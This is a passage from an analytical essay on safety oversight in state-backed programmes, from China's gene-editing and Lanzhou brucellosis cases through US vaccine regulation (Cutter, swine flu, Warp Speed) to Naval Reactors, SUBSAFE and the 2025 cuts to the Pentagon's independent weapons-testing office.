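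He Jiankui's public statement is probably more reliable. He said the money came partly from his own pocket and partly from a start-up fund the university gave him when it recruited him. If so, some public money supported the work, though possibly without any agency approving it for that purpose. The neuroscientist Mu-ming Poo, quoted by BioEdge, also thought official funding unlikely but said He might have used other government grants. Jing-Bao Nie, a bioethicist in New Zealand, suspected that officials had encouraged He and then made him a scapegoat.

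In 2003, the science and health ministries issued guidelines that prohibited researchers from implanting edited embryos. The guidelines failed partly because one hospital committee's approval was enough to make an experiment look legitimate. He Jiankui forged that approval, and the doctors who implanted the embryos did not know they had been edited. An expert quoted in China Daily's *Ethics reviews need upgrade, experts say* argued that requiring national approval would have prevented the experiment, because no national body would have agreed to it. That seems too confident, since He might have forged the national approval too, or never applied for it. But if there had been a public list of nationally approved trials, the doctors could have checked whether the experiment was on it.

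In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced He to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan ($430,000). Two collaborators received shorter sentences, one of them suspended. The trial was closed to the public. The court convicted him of "illegal medical practice", according to BioSpace's *Chinese CRISPR Researcher Receives 3-Year Prison Sentence and $430,000 Fine*, because Chinese criminal law had no specific offence of implanting an edited embryo. Nearly a year earlier, the official account of the investigation had described He's work as clearly prohibited without naming the law he had broken, according to Scientific American's *Scientist behind "CRISPR Babies" Fired by University* (2019). An amendment to the criminal law created a specific offence in March 2021. Implanting an edited or cloned human embryo now carries up to three years in prison in serious cases, and three to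 seven years in especially serious ones.

### The Lanzhou release

The plant in Lanzhou belonged to China Animal Husbandry, a state-controlled company, and made a vaccine against brucellosis, a disease that people can catch from livestock. The plant did manufacturing, so it only loosely fits the definition of a research programme, but the same system of ministries and local governments regulated it. From 24 July to 20 August 2019 the plant used expired disinfectant, which failed to kill all the bacteria in its waste gas. The wind carried the bacteria to a state veterinary research institute nearby and to the surrounding neighbourhoods.

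The 2004 laboratory regulation covers research, teaching, testing and diagnosis, so the production line came mainly under the agriculture ministry's rules for veterinary medicines. The plant was already supposed to sterilise its exhaust. Unlike the untested method in Beijing, this fault took no scientific insight to find. An inspector could have found it by reading the disinfectant labels during those four weeks, so more frequent inspection might well have helped.

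In December 2019 the local authorities attributed just over 200 infections to the plant, according to China Daily's *Hundreds infected by bacteria in emissions*. Yicai Global's *China's Lanzhou Reports Over 3,200 Brucellosis Cases Due to Vaccine Lab Fumes* gives 3,245 by mid-September 2020, from more than 21,800 people tested. *Brucellosis Outbreak in China, 2019* reports 10,528 out of 68,571 by the end of November. About 15 per cent tested positive both times, so the total tripled mainly because the city tested three times as many people. These were antibody tests, and some people who tested positive may never have felt ill. Antibiotics usually cure brucellosis, but they work best when started early, and most of these people learned of their infection more than a year after the release.

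The authorities stopped production and revoked the plant's licence to make the vaccine, and the plant said it had punished eight employees. The release is harder to link to a new rule. China's Biosecurity Law took effect in April 2021, but the legislature had begun considering a draft in October 2019, before the infections became public. The Covid-19 pandemic then made the law urgent.

### The laws of 2021 and 2026

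The Biosecurity Law brought laboratories, biotechnology research and epidemic control under one statute. It classifies biotechnology research as high, medium or low risk. According to China Justice Observer, only organisations legally established in China may do high-risk or medium-risk work, and they must get approval for it or register it. Clinical research on new biomedical technologies must pass an ethics review and take place in a suitable medical institution.

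The *Biosecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2020) also promotes the field it regulates, by requiring government departments to speed up the building of high-level pathogen laboratories. The departments responsible for safety thus also have a legal duty to expand the number of hazardous sites, much as the American Atomic Energy Commission did with reactors. China may well need more of these laboratories, but a law can promote and regulate a field without giving both jobs to the same officials.

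Rules for new medical techniques took longer. The health commission issued a draft soon after the He case, but the State Council's *Regulation on the Administration of Clinical Research on and Clinical Translational Application* (2025) took effect only on 1 May 2026, almost seven and a half years after He's announcement. Gu, Zheng and colleagues, lawyers who advise companies in this field, write that drug rules improved steadily in the meantime while those for medical techniques lagged. Caixin's *China Moves to Tighten Oversight of Cutting-Edge Biomedical Therapies* (2026) reports that loopholes had allowed some institutions to profit from experimental treatments.

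Under the new regulation, only hospitals in China's top grade may run trials of a new technique. A trial needs evidence from laboratory and animal studies, and the hospital's academic and ethics committees must approve it. The hospital then has five working days to register the trial with the national health department, with proof of where the money comes from. The department publishes a list of registered trials and has experts assess them. It may suspend a trial that poses a risk and must end one that poses a major risk. The department must also approve a technique before hospitals can put it into ordinary use on patients.

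The regulation allows national officials to stop a trial, but they generally use this power after a hospital committee has approved it. Critics of the He case had wanted national officials to approve the riskiest work before it began. In Times Higher Education's *China 'must close gene editing loopholes'* (2023), the sociologist Joy Zhang warned that privately funded researchers could bypass rules that applied to publicly funded ones. The regulation addresses this gap by covering all clinical research on these techniques in mainland China, regardless of who funds it.

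The regulation's penalties are much heavier than those in ministry guidelines. A hospital that runs a prohibited trial can be fined up to 10 million yuan ($1.4 million), or 20 times its illegal gains if these reach 1 million yuan. The staff responsible face bans of ten years to life from such research. Hospitals must keep trial records for 30 years, or permanently if the research involves offspring. Local health departments can enter sites, copy records and seal equipment, but the regulation sets no minimum number of inspectors and no budget for them.

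### Quick reform and slow discovery

Defenders of the Chinese system can cite its speed once leaders decide to act. The State Council issued a national laboratory regulation less than seven months after reporting the SARS outbreak. In the United States, GAO asked in 2009 for a single body to oversee the growth of high-containment laboratories and never got one. Scholars also have some influence. Issues in Science and Technology's *Chinese Academics Are Becoming a Force for Good Governance* describes how the bioethicist Zhai Xiaomei and others persuaded ministries to support a scientist whose earlier work on embryos had caused an outcry abroad but broken no rule.

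The speed varies a great deal, however.

| Event | From the event to official disclosure | From disclosure to a binding national rule |
|---|---|---|
| SARS escapes | About 11 weeks from the first known illnesses | Under 7 months |
| Gene-edited children | He announced the births himself | 27 months to the criminal law; 89 months to the clinical research regulation |
| Lanzhou release | About 4 months after it ended; more than a year for the full scale | About 16 months to the Biosecurity Law, which legislators were already considering |

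Central authority was most effective when the danger was immediate and the remedy fell within a familiar public health system. It did much less to speed up rules for a growing medical industry, where ministries had to agree on which treatments hospitals could offer and charge for. The health commission eventually published its draft procedure for approving new techniques on 19 April 2026 and took comments for less than a week, which left little time to contest the details. According to LexisNexis' *NHC Issues the Work Rules for the Approval of Clinical Translational Application* (2026), the final rules took effect on 1 May.

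The opposing view is that limited press freedom and local incentives delay the discovery of problems. Lanzhou is the strongest evidence for this, because the city took more than a year to reveal how far the infection had spread, although testing too few people can also cause such a delay. In Beijing, the main delay occurred because an institute did not report sick staff and doctors did not suspect SARS, so a free press might not have helped. In the Shenzhen case, the American magazine *MIT Technology Review* found the experiment in China's public trial registry just before He announced the births. Zhang argues that censorship of the case afterwards prevented a necessary debate about research ethics.

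Democracies, too, have often made safety rules only after a disaster. In 1938, the United States began requiring proof that new drugs were safe, after a poisonous medicine killed more than 100 people. Congress passed its main law on research with human subjects in 1974, two years after newspapers revealed that government doctors had left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated in a study in Tuskegee, Alabama. That study had run for 40 years in a country with a free press, and for much of that time its doctors published their results in medical journals. There are exceptions, such as the American safety guidelines for recombinant DNA, which were issued in 1976, before any known accident.

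The United States and China differ more in what can happen once somebody suspects a problem. After the Tuskegee story broke, reporters and congressional committees could pursue it without permission from the health service that had run the study. China's 2026 regulation invites complaints, promises to protect informants and rewards those whose reports prove true. But the complaints go to local health departments, and the local governments they belong to may own the hospital concerned or have helped to attract the research.

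## Vaccine programmes and the power to refuse approval

In most of the programmes described so far, work went ahead unless somebody stopped it, but nobody may sell a vaccine until a regulator approves it. The developer has to show that the vaccine is safe, and a regulator who is not satisfied can withhold approval. This power helped American testing keep up with an extremely fast programme in 2020. It had failed badly in 1955, when the regulator was small and in a hurry.

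### Live virus in the Cutter vaccine

Charitable donations paid for most of the development of Jonas Salk's polio vaccine and for its huge field trial in 1954, so the programme was not state-directed. The federal government's job was to license the vaccine. Researchers announced in April 1955 that it worked, and the government licensed it within hours, according to *‘Injections-While-You-Dance’*, a history of polio publicity in Britain. A small laboratory at the NIH did the licensing work and relied heavily on the manufacturers' own test records.

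Manufacturers made the vaccine by killing poliovirus with formaldehyde. Several batches from Cutter Laboratories in California passed the mandatory safety tests but still contained live virus. Treanor's (2006) review of Paul Offit's book *The Cutter Incident* lists among the causes a killing procedure that the manufacturers did not completely understand. The laboratories at Dugway and in Beijing later made similar mistakes with anthrax and SARS. Testing samples from a finished batch is a weak safeguard against incomplete killing. If 100 litres of vaccine contain ten live virus particles, a half-litre sample has only about a 5 per cent chance of containing one.

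About 400,000 people received Cutter's vaccine over ten days in April, and some 120,000 of the doses were contaminated. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* reports 164 cases of severe paralysis and 10 deaths. *Vaccine Hesitancy* also reports 10 deaths but says 200 people were permanently disabled, perhaps because it includes milder paralysis. Some victims were unvaccinated and caught the virus from vaccinated children.

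The field trial had shown that Salk's vaccine worked, but not that every company could make it safely in bulk. The government suspended the programme, tightened the tests and, within months, replaced the small laboratory with a larger Division of Biologics Standards. In 1972 the division's work moved to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which still approves American vaccines.

### A campaign stopped by its own monitoring

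The swine flu campaign of 1976 was a state programme from the start. In February a new flu virus, similar to the one behind the 1918 pandemic, infected more than 200 recruits at Fort Dix in New Jersey. *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006) describes what followed, but Sencer headed the CDC at the time and Millar ran the campaign, so they were defending their own work.

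The CDC proposed that the government buy enough vaccine for the whole population, and Congress funded the programme, which had a budget of $137 million. One member of the CDC's advisory committee favoured stockpiling the vaccine and waiting, but the CDC feared that the virus would then spread faster than people could be vaccinated. The manufacturers refused to release the vaccine until the government agreed to cover claims for injuries. The campaign vaccinated about 45 million people in ten weeks.

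The unit that ran the campaign had also set up a centre to look for harmful effects, and the centre received reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a disorder in which the immune system attacks the nerves and can cause paralysis. Some people develop the syndrome every year without being vaccinated, and intensive searching always finds more of these cases. Epidemiologists therefore argued over whether the apparent increase was real, and most concluded that it was. Federal officials halted the campaign on 16 December, with no sign that the virus was spreading.

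*Risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome after 2010–2011 influenza vaccination* puts the risk after the 1976 vaccination at 7.6 times the normal rate, or about ten extra cases per million vaccinations. That rate would mean roughly 450 extra cases among 45 million people. A trial that vaccinated 15,000 people would have had, on average, about 0.17 cases in total, so even a very large trial would probably have missed the problem.

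The CDC had promoted the campaign but also collected the evidence that ended it. This is a better record than the Atomic Energy Commission's, though the decision was also easier, because nobody was catching the flu and the vaccine therefore had no benefit to outweigh even a small risk. Sencer and Millar argue that if the virus had been spreading, the vaccine's protection would have far outweighed its danger, and they are probably right. They still call their own surveillance system the campaign's "Trojan horse". A new health secretary dismissed Sencer in February 1977.

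### How Operation Warp Speed saved time

The US government announced Operation Warp Speed on 15 May 2020. The health and defence departments ran it together. Its goal was 300 million doses of a Covid-19 vaccine, with the first available by January 2021. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) reports that the two departments had committed about $13 billion by the end of 2020. D’Souza, Hoyt and colleagues write in *Can Operation Warp Speed Serve as a Model for Accelerating Innovations* that most accounts put the full budget at $18 billion. The programme backed six vaccines based on three technologies, in case one technology failed.

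A new vaccine usually takes ten years or more, partly because companies finish one step before starting the next. Two companies told GAO that they do this partly to limit their financial risk, since each phase is expensive and its results help them decide whether to fund the next. A sponsor willing to lose money can therefore remove much of the delay without changing the tests.

| Step | Ordinary practice | Under Warp Speed | What could go wrong |
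|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale manufacturing | Mostly waits for trial results | Began during the trials | The government pays for doses nobody can use |
| Animal studies | Usually come before human trials | At least half the companies started human trials with some unfinished | Early volunteers face more risk |
| Review before the final trial | About six months at one company | Three weeks at the same company | Reviewers miss a warning sign |
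| Choice of dose | Researchers look for the lowest effective dose | One company skipped this search | People receive more than they need |
| Final trial | Several hundred to thousands of volunteers | About 30,000 or more | The trial costs more |

Running the work in parallel sped up development, but the animal studies and the three-week review saved time at some risk to volunteers. D'Souza and colleagues are therefore nearly, but not entirely, right that safety was not compromised. The companies reduced the risk by relying on data from earlier vaccines made with the same technology. One company had more than ten previous animal toxicology studies, none of which had raised a safety concern. All six companies also tested their vaccines on small groups of people before moving to large ones.

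The government did not bear all the financial risk either. GAO dates the production contracts for all six vaccines to between July and November 2020, before the FDA had authorised any of them. But Moncef Slaoui, the programme's scientific head, told BioCentury that Pfizer had carried all the financial risk of the vaccine it developed with the German company BioNTech. The American contribution to that vaccine was mainly a promise to buy the doses if it succeeded. Two of the six vaccines never received American approval, though the government had promised up to $1.2 billion for AstraZeneca's and up to $2.1 billion for Sanofi and GSK's.

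Manufacturing early also recreated some of the conditions of 1955. Factories were short of trained people, and Warp Speed asked the Defense Department to lend 16 quality control staff to two sites. In early 2021 workers at a contractor's plant in Baltimore contaminated up to 15 million doses' worth of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine with ingredients from AstraZeneca's. Quality checks caught the mistake, and the FDA had not yet cleared the plant to supply the public, so none of the contaminated vaccine reached patients.

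### What the large trials had to prove

In a vaccine trial of this kind, chance decides who gets the vaccine and who gets a placebo, and neither the volunteers nor their doctors know which. Researchers then wait for people to fall ill. Pfizer's trial randomised 43,548 people. *Targeting COVID-19 Vaccine Hesitancy in Minority Populations in the US* gives the result as eight cases of Covid-19 in the vaccine group and 162 in the placebo group. With groups of equal size,

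efficacy = 1 − 8/162 ≈ 95 per cent

The length of such a trial depends on how quickly cases accumulate. Some of Warp Speed's speed came from the rapid spread of the virus in the autumn of 2020, which let the trials finish in months. At half the infection rate, the same trial would have needed about twice as long to collect its 170 cases.

In June 2020 the FDA said it expected a vaccine to prevent at least 50 per cent of cases, and that the lower end of the statistical range around the estimate should be above 30 per cent. The second condition guards against a lucky result. If a vaccine appeared exactly 50 per cent effective, the trial would need roughly 150 cases to meet that condition. Pfizer's vaccine was so effective that a far smaller trial would have met the standard. The large number of volunteers mattered more for finding side effects.

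Each trial also had a data monitoring board, a group of outside experts who could see which volunteers had received the vaccine while the company could not. A board can recommend a pause if it sees signs of harm, or an early end if the results are already clear. AstraZeneca paused its trials in September 2020 after a British volunteer developed a serious neurological illness, and the FDA kept the American trial on hold until late October. The following March, AstraZeneca announced 79 per cent efficacy in that trial. The board objected that the company might have used outdated figures, and the government published the objection. Within days, AstraZeneca corrected the result to 76 per cent.

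### The argument over two months

For an emergency authorisation, which permits the use of an unlicensed product during a declared emergency, the FDA also wanted volunteers followed for a median of at least two months after the last dose. Krause and Gruber (2020) worked in the FDA's vaccine office, which Gruber directed. In *Emergency Use Authorization of Covid Vaccines*, they explain that harmful effects that vaccines plausibly cause generally begin within six weeks, so two months leaves a little time to observe and assess them. The FDA normally wants at least six months of safety data before it licenses a vaccine, and the World Health Organization had proposed three months of efficacy data for its own emergency list. The FDA had therefore shortened the follow-up, but it had not reduced the number of cases required to show whether the vaccine worked.

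Even this reduced requirement meant that no vaccine could be ready before the presidential election on 3 November. The House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis reported in 2022 that the White House had held up the FDA's guidance for weeks. Mark Meadows, the White House chief of staff, was among those who objected, and President Trump said publicly that the White House "may or may not approve it". Stephen Hahn, the FDA commissioner, resisted changing the text because he expected any change to leak and damage confidence in the vaccines.

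On 6 October the FDA put the two-month requirement into briefing papers for a public meeting of its advisory committee, after telling the White House but without asking permission. Meadows rang later that day to say the guidance was approved. Much of this account comes from Hahn, whom Trump had appointed, and the briefing papers were public, though PBS NewsHour's *House panel says Trump staffers pressured FDA to authorize unproven COVID-19 treatment* (2022) notes that Democrats led the subcommittee.

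The FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization for Vaccines to Prevent COVID-19* (2020) is marked "Contains Nonbinding Recommendations", but companies followed it because the FDA could reject their applications. In September, nine of them had promised not to seek approval without results from large trials.

When the advisory committee met on 22 October, its members broadly agreed that the FDA should accept no less than the guidance recommended, according to FDA (2020), and some thought two months was too short. RAPS, which covers regulatory affairs, reports that the consumer representative, Sheldon Toubman, asked, "Isn't two months a little short?" The experts who publicly questioned the standard wanted more evidence than it required, whereas the White House wanted less.

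On 10 December the committee reviewed Pfizer's results, and that evening Hahn told Meadows that the FDA had decided to authorise the vaccine. The next morning Trump demanded on Twitter that Hahn release it at once. Meadows then phoned Hahn and made a remark that Hahn thought might refer to his job. Newspapers reported that Meadows had told him to resign if the FDA did not authorise the vaccine that day. The FDA did so that day, but because it had already decided to, the threat probably affected the timing of the announcement more than the decision.

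The FDA had done worse with Covid treatments. In March 2020 it authorised hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that Trump had praised, on little evidence, and it withdrew the authorisation in June. In August it authorised plasma from recovered patients the day before the Republican convention began, after Trump had complained about delays. Hahn badly overstated the benefits at a White House press conference and later apologised. The agency had the same legal power over treatments as over vaccines, but with the vaccines it also had large trials close to producing results and a standard it had published before anyone knew those results. This made giving in to pressure much more embarrassing.

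The FDA's independence was also limited because it belongs to the health department, which was jointly running Warp Speed. Hahn later told the subcommittee that separating the agency from the department should be strongly considered. Peter Marks, the FDA official in charge of vaccines, had helped to plan Warp Speed but withdrew early on, partly to keep the FDA's reviewers separate from it. In March 2025 he resigned under pressure from a later health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr.

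### Approval before the large trials in Russia and China

Russia and China also developed vaccines with heavy state support, but they allowed people outside trials to have them much sooner.

| Vaccine | First approval for use outside trials | Evidence at the time | Efficacy in later large trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sputnik V (Russia) | August 2020 | Early trials with 76 volunteers | 92% |
| Sinopharm's Beijing vaccine (China) | Summer 2020 | Early trials | 78% |
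| Sinovac (China) | Summer 2020 | Early trials | 51% in Brazil, 84% in Turkey |
| Pfizer–BioNTech | December 2020 | Large trial with 43,548 volunteers | 95%, known before approval |

A Russian state institute developed Sputnik V, and the health ministry registered it before its large trial had begun. China had so little Covid that its companies had to run their large trials abroad. Meanwhile the government allowed emergency vaccination of groups such as medical staff and border workers, and by November Sinopharm said that nearly a million people had received its vaccines. Chinese officials had a reasonable argument for early vaccination, because Sinopharm and Sinovac both used killed virus, a method with a long record, and people at high risk of infection had more to gain from an early dose.

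All three vaccines turned out to work, but this was uncertain in the summer of 2020. The German company CureVac had a vaccine that used the same general technology as Pfizer's and had shown encouraging early results. Its large trial found 48 per cent efficacy in 2021, just below the FDA's minimum, and the company withdrew the vaccine from review. A government that had registered it after the early trials would have given people a much less effective vaccine than the alternatives.

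Early approval can also undermine the large trial. Once people can get a vaccine, fewer will accept a chance of receiving a placebo. Krause and Gruber worried about this even when authorisation was based on a large trial. Russia's large trial stopped recruiting early, in December 2020, and the efficacy figure published the following February came from an interim analysis of nearly 22,000 volunteers. Outside scientists questioned inconsistencies in the published figures and could not get the underlying data. The World Health Organization never put Sputnik V on its emergency use list. In early 2021, most Russians polled said they did not want the vaccine, although distrust of the government probably explains much of that.

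### The price of waiting

Warp Speed's designers paid for doses to be made before the trial results arrived, so that they would not have to shorten the most important trial. If the trial failed, the doses would be wasted, but if it succeeded, vaccinations could begin within days. Officials who have already paid for doses have a motive to approve them, so people who were not running the programme had to make the decision.

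A critic can answer that even this was too cautious. Britain authorised Pfizer's vaccine on 2 December, nine days before the United States. D'Souza and colleagues cite an estimate that vaccines from Warp Speed prevented 235,000 American deaths in their first ten months, an average of almost 800 a day. Moving the entire rollout nine days earlier might have saved several thousand more people. That is an upper estimate, because factories could not have moved their output forward, and companies had released only 63.7 million doses by the end of January. Still, people died because the FDA's review took three weeks. Critics have a stronger case against the length of that review and the gap before the advisory meeting, since neither produced new data on how well the vaccine worked.

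### Harms too rare for a trial

Even the largest trials could not find every danger. GAO gives early rates of 11.1 cases of anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, per million doses of Pfizer's vaccine and 2.5 per million of Moderna's. At Pfizer's rate, giving one dose to each of the roughly 21,700 people in its vaccine group would have caused about 0.24 cases. The trials had also excluded people with a history of severe reactions to vaccines. In April 2021 American officials paused Johnson & Johnson's vaccine for ten days after finding six cases of a rare clotting disorder among nearly seven million recipients. Heart inflammation after the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines, mostly in young men, also became clear only that spring.

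The trials needed more people to detect these reactions. Running them longer would not have helped much, because the reactions usually appear within days or weeks. Researchers would have to vaccinate about three million people to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing even one case of a harm that affects one person in a million. For harms this rare, monitoring after release is part of the safety test, as it was in 1976, and somebody must still be able to stop the programme when the monitors find a problem.

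Vaccine regulators also had an established way to test what they oversaw, an advantage few other overseers have. Researchers had been running randomised vaccine trials for decades, and people broadly agreed that a Covid vaccine should be judged by counting those who fell ill. Toubman did object that most trials counted Covid of any severity, and the FDA warned in slides that an early success might not settle how well a vaccine prevented the most severe cases. But *Advancing development of medical countermeasures* describes FDA staff checking the endpoints and statistical power of government-backed trials in advance, so that a company knew what result would count as a success.

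Regulators of emergency reactor cooling in 1970 had no comparable test, and advocates of a Warp Speed for AI do not have one either. A regulator without such a test can still refuse approval, but it has to defend the refusal with a judgement that the developer can dispute, while the programme's sponsor waits for an answer.

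## Safety authority and independent testing in military programmes

Armed forces seldom answer to an outside regulator with the FDA's power to withhold approval. They choose their own weapons, decide when the weapons are ready, and keep many of the details secret. The United States has protected safety under these conditions in two different ways. Naval Reactors both builds and regulates the Navy's nuclear propulsion plants. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), a Pentagon official who builds no weapons, checks whether weapons built by others work in realistic combat conditions.

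### A builder that regulates itself

Naval Reactors belongs to both the Navy and the Department of Energy. Hyman Rickover, later an admiral, founded it in the late 1940s and ran it until 1982. The Department of Energy's *Powering the Navy* describes its responsibility as "cradle-to-grave", from designing a reactor to maintaining and disposing of it. Headquarters therefore cannot blame a separate design office or a lax outside inspector if a valve fails at sea.

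Executive Order 12344 (Reagan Library, 1982) gives the director an eight-year term and requires the president to approve the appointment. A director who accepts a doubtful design will therefore often still be in office when the problems appear. A naval officer in the post is nominated for admiral, the highest peacetime rank, and so has little prospect of further promotion. The Secretaries of the Navy and of Energy can cut the term short, but only if both agree. Under *50 USC 2406*, the director reports to the Energy Secretary through the head of the nuclear weapons agency, but can also go to the Secretary directly. Congress gave the order the force of law in 1984, so a president cannot undo it alone.

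A small headquarters staff controls the training facilities. The director personally interviews officers who want to join, and trainees must qualify on a working reactor before they run one at sea. Headquarters also keeps its own representatives at the shipyards. The same organisation therefore writes the rules, selects the people who will follow them, and hears about violations without waiting for the shipyards to report them.

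The Navy says its ships have accumulated more than 7,000 reactor-years without a reactor accident. Admiral Frank Bowman, then director of the Navy's reactor programme, credited a culture of safety when he testified to Congress after the Columbia accident (Bowman, in *Statement of Admiral F. L. "Skip" Bowman*). He was assessing his own programme, and the record is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. American power stations have had one major core meltdown, at Three Mile Island, in roughly 5,000 reactor-years. At that rate, the Navy would have had about a one-in-four chance of reaching 7,000 without an accident. Naval reactors are also smaller and often run well below full power, though they work in cramped ships that can collide or come under attack.

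The organisation has also had failures of discipline. In 2007 the Navy discovered that crew members on the submarine USS *Hampton* had skipped required checks of the reactor's water and falsified the records. In 2014 the Navy expelled at least 34 sailors for cheating on qualification exams at a reactor training site in South Carolina. In both cases it found the problem itself and removed people for it.

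This record is evidence against the view that promotion and regulation must always sit in separate agencies. The Atomic Energy Commission also had both duties, yet it did much worse. One likely reason is that an accident at a commercial reactor would have mostly harmed people outside the commission, whereas a naval reactor accident would kill the Navy's own sailors and might lead foreign ports to refuse its nuclear ships.

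Naval Reactors is not entirely self-regulating. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards have reviewed its designs, although they cannot forbid the Navy to use them. Making the builder responsible for safety does not guarantee it. The Soviet navy ran its own reactors without an independent regulator and had several lethal accidents, including a loss of cooling on the submarine K-19 in 1961 and an explosion during refuelling in 1985 that killed ten people.

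### SUBSAFE after the loss of the *Thresher*

On 10 April 1963, the submarine USS *Thresher* sank during a test dive off New England. All 129 people on board died, 17 of them civilians (Eccles 2013, *Submarine Safety in the U.S. Navy*). The Navy's court of inquiry thought a pipe joint had probably burst in the engine room and that the spray had damaged electrical equipment, which shut down the reactor. The crew tried to surface by blowing water out of the ballast tanks with compressed air. Later tests on a sister boat suggested that moisture in the air had frozen and blocked the flow.

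The Navy set up SUBSAFE, its submarine safety programme, the same year. It aims only to give "maximum reasonable assurance" that the hull will keep water out and that the crew can recover if it doesn't. It covers the structures, systems and components that matter for those two things, while other programmes deal with fire, weapons and the reactor. To certify a boat, the Navy needs documents showing that the design, materials, workmanship and tests of every covered part met the requirements. Anyone who later opens a certified system must record the work and certify the system again.

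Government inspectors at each shipyard check the work, and teams from the headquarters of the Naval Sea Systems Command audit each boat and the yard's general procedures. The U.S. Navy calls the audit of the boat critical to certification for sea trials and unrestricted operations. The Navy's technical authorities can therefore keep a submarine from sailing by withholding the certificate. They belong to the organisation that buys the submarines, but they don't run the construction schedule. In *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, Sullivan (2003) told Congress that his office, which handled ship design and engineering, was the authority for SUBSAFE's technical requirements. A programme manager who is running late cannot waive a requirement alone. The Columbia board wanted the same separation for NASA.

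The US Navy lost 16 submarines to non-combat causes between 1915 and 1963 by its usual count, about one every three years. Since then it has lost one, USS *Scorpion*, which sank in 1968 with 99 men for reasons that remain uncertain. *Scorpion* was not certified because the Navy had postponed part of its SUBSAFE work. Orzalli, a retired admiral who chaired the SUBSAFE oversight committee, writes that the Navy lost no certified submarine in the programme's first 50 years.

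The comparison somewhat overstates SUBSAFE's effect, because many of the early losses involved primitive boats. Only three of the 16 came after the Second World War, or about one every six years. Even at that lower rate, the Navy would have lost about 11 submarines since 1963, so the improvement is large. Better technology can't easily explain all of it, since the Soviet and Russian navies lost several nuclear submarines over the same decades, including the *Kursk* in 2000. SUBSAFE isn't designed to prevent every accident. In 2005 USS *San Francisco* hit an undersea mountain at high speed, killing one sailor, but the hull held and the crew brought the boat home.

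The audits can miss falsified results for decades. Between 1985 and 2017, a metallurgist at a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, falsified strength tests on more than 240 batches of steel for submarine hulls. Her employer found out when another employee noticed altered records. No submarine is known to have failed because of the steel, perhaps because the Navy's safety margins were generous or because it was lucky. An audit that checks whether paperwork is complete will not necessarily detect invented numbers.

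### An independent tester inside the Pentagon

Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983, after a 91–5 vote in the Senate. Legislators were angry about the M16 rifle, which had jammed in combat in Vietnam, and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun, which was failing its tests. The military services that wanted the weapons had also run those tests. The president nominates the director and the Senate confirms the appointment, according to MeriTalk's *DoD Downsizing Operational Test and Evaluation Office*. The director reports to both the Defense Secretary and Congress.

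The services still carry out most of the testing. A major weapon cannot begin operational tests, in which ordinary troops use it under realistic conditions, until the director approves the test plan. It cannot go into full production until those tests are over and the director has reported on them. A damning report does not prevent production, however. Once the results are in, the director has little authority left to stop the weapon, and Congress and the Secretary decide what to do.

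DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) records that the office approved 87 test plans and 28 broader test strategies in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025. It refused one of each because the services had not provided enough resources to check the computer models behind the tests. It judged the testing adequate in 16 of 26 evaluations, partly adequate in six and inadequate in four. Of the 11 systems whose effectiveness it could assess, it rated four fully effective, compared with 89 of 167 over the previous nine years. Both sets of results suggest that weapons often reach operational testing with serious faults, though 11 systems are too few to show that weapons are getting worse.

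### The cuts of May 2025

On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's operational testing office to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military staff. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) says that an internal review found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons. Contractor support was to end within seven days. All senior civilian leaders went on leave, and Hegseth put the Navy's deputy for testing in temporary charge.

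The size of the cut depends on the starting point.

| What the figure counts | Before the order | Under the order | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised civilian posts | 126 | 30 | 76% |
| Civilian posts with someone in them | 106 | 30 | 72% |
| Civilian posts in GAO's breakdown by unit | 89 | 30 | 66% |
| Civilian and military staff, by the Pentagon's count | 94 | 45 | 52% |

The common claim that the Pentagon's testing office lost about half its staff comes from the Pentagon's count, which Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) reported at the time. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) gives the number of filled posts. By any of these measures, the office lost more than half its civilian expertise, though it had partly recovered by January 2026, when it had 45 civilian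 posts. Its budget fell by almost 80 per cent.

Hegseth expected to save more than $300 million a year. That comes to over $3 million for each civilian post the order removed, so most of the money must have come from contractors and test programmes. The $300 million equals about 0.02 per cent of the $1.5 trillion defence budget that the Pentagon later proposed for 2027.

DOT&E's oversight list of weapons shrank too, from 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 to 173 a year later, after several years between 237 and 266. The most careful source for these figures is GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). Other counts differ because they use different starting lists. The Office of Senator Warren (2025) counted 94 removals from a list of 251, covering at least $74.5 billion of weapons. POGO's *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops* counted 99, including operational testing of the Army's new rifle.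 Some programmes left the list for ordinary reasons, such as finished tests, cancellations or mergers, but DOT&E removed others because it decided they no longer needed its oversight.

The shorter list of programmes makes the office look better staffed. Based on GAO's breakdown by unit, the office had about 34 civilian posts per 100 programmes before the order and 26 in January 2026. If the list had stayed at 265 programmes, the January figure would have been 17. These ratios exclude the contractors, whose departure cut off access to test data for about two months.

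Hegseth defended the cuts as part of a wider argument for speed. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) quotes him as saying, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." This trade can be reasonable for drones, because a soldier who waits two years for a perfect one fights without it until then, and a cheap one with a fault may be easy to replace. The argument is much weaker for a missile defence system, which may get its first realistic trial in an actual attack. Accepting more risk also requires a rough estimate of its size, which the tests were meant to provide.

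Former senior defence officials told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the order might speed up delivery but could remove a critical independent check (*Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*). Congress responded with a law requiring the Secretary to request enough money for the director's legal duties. In an August 2026 letter, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross complained that the department had still produced no analysis to justify the order (Office of Senator Warren, 2026).

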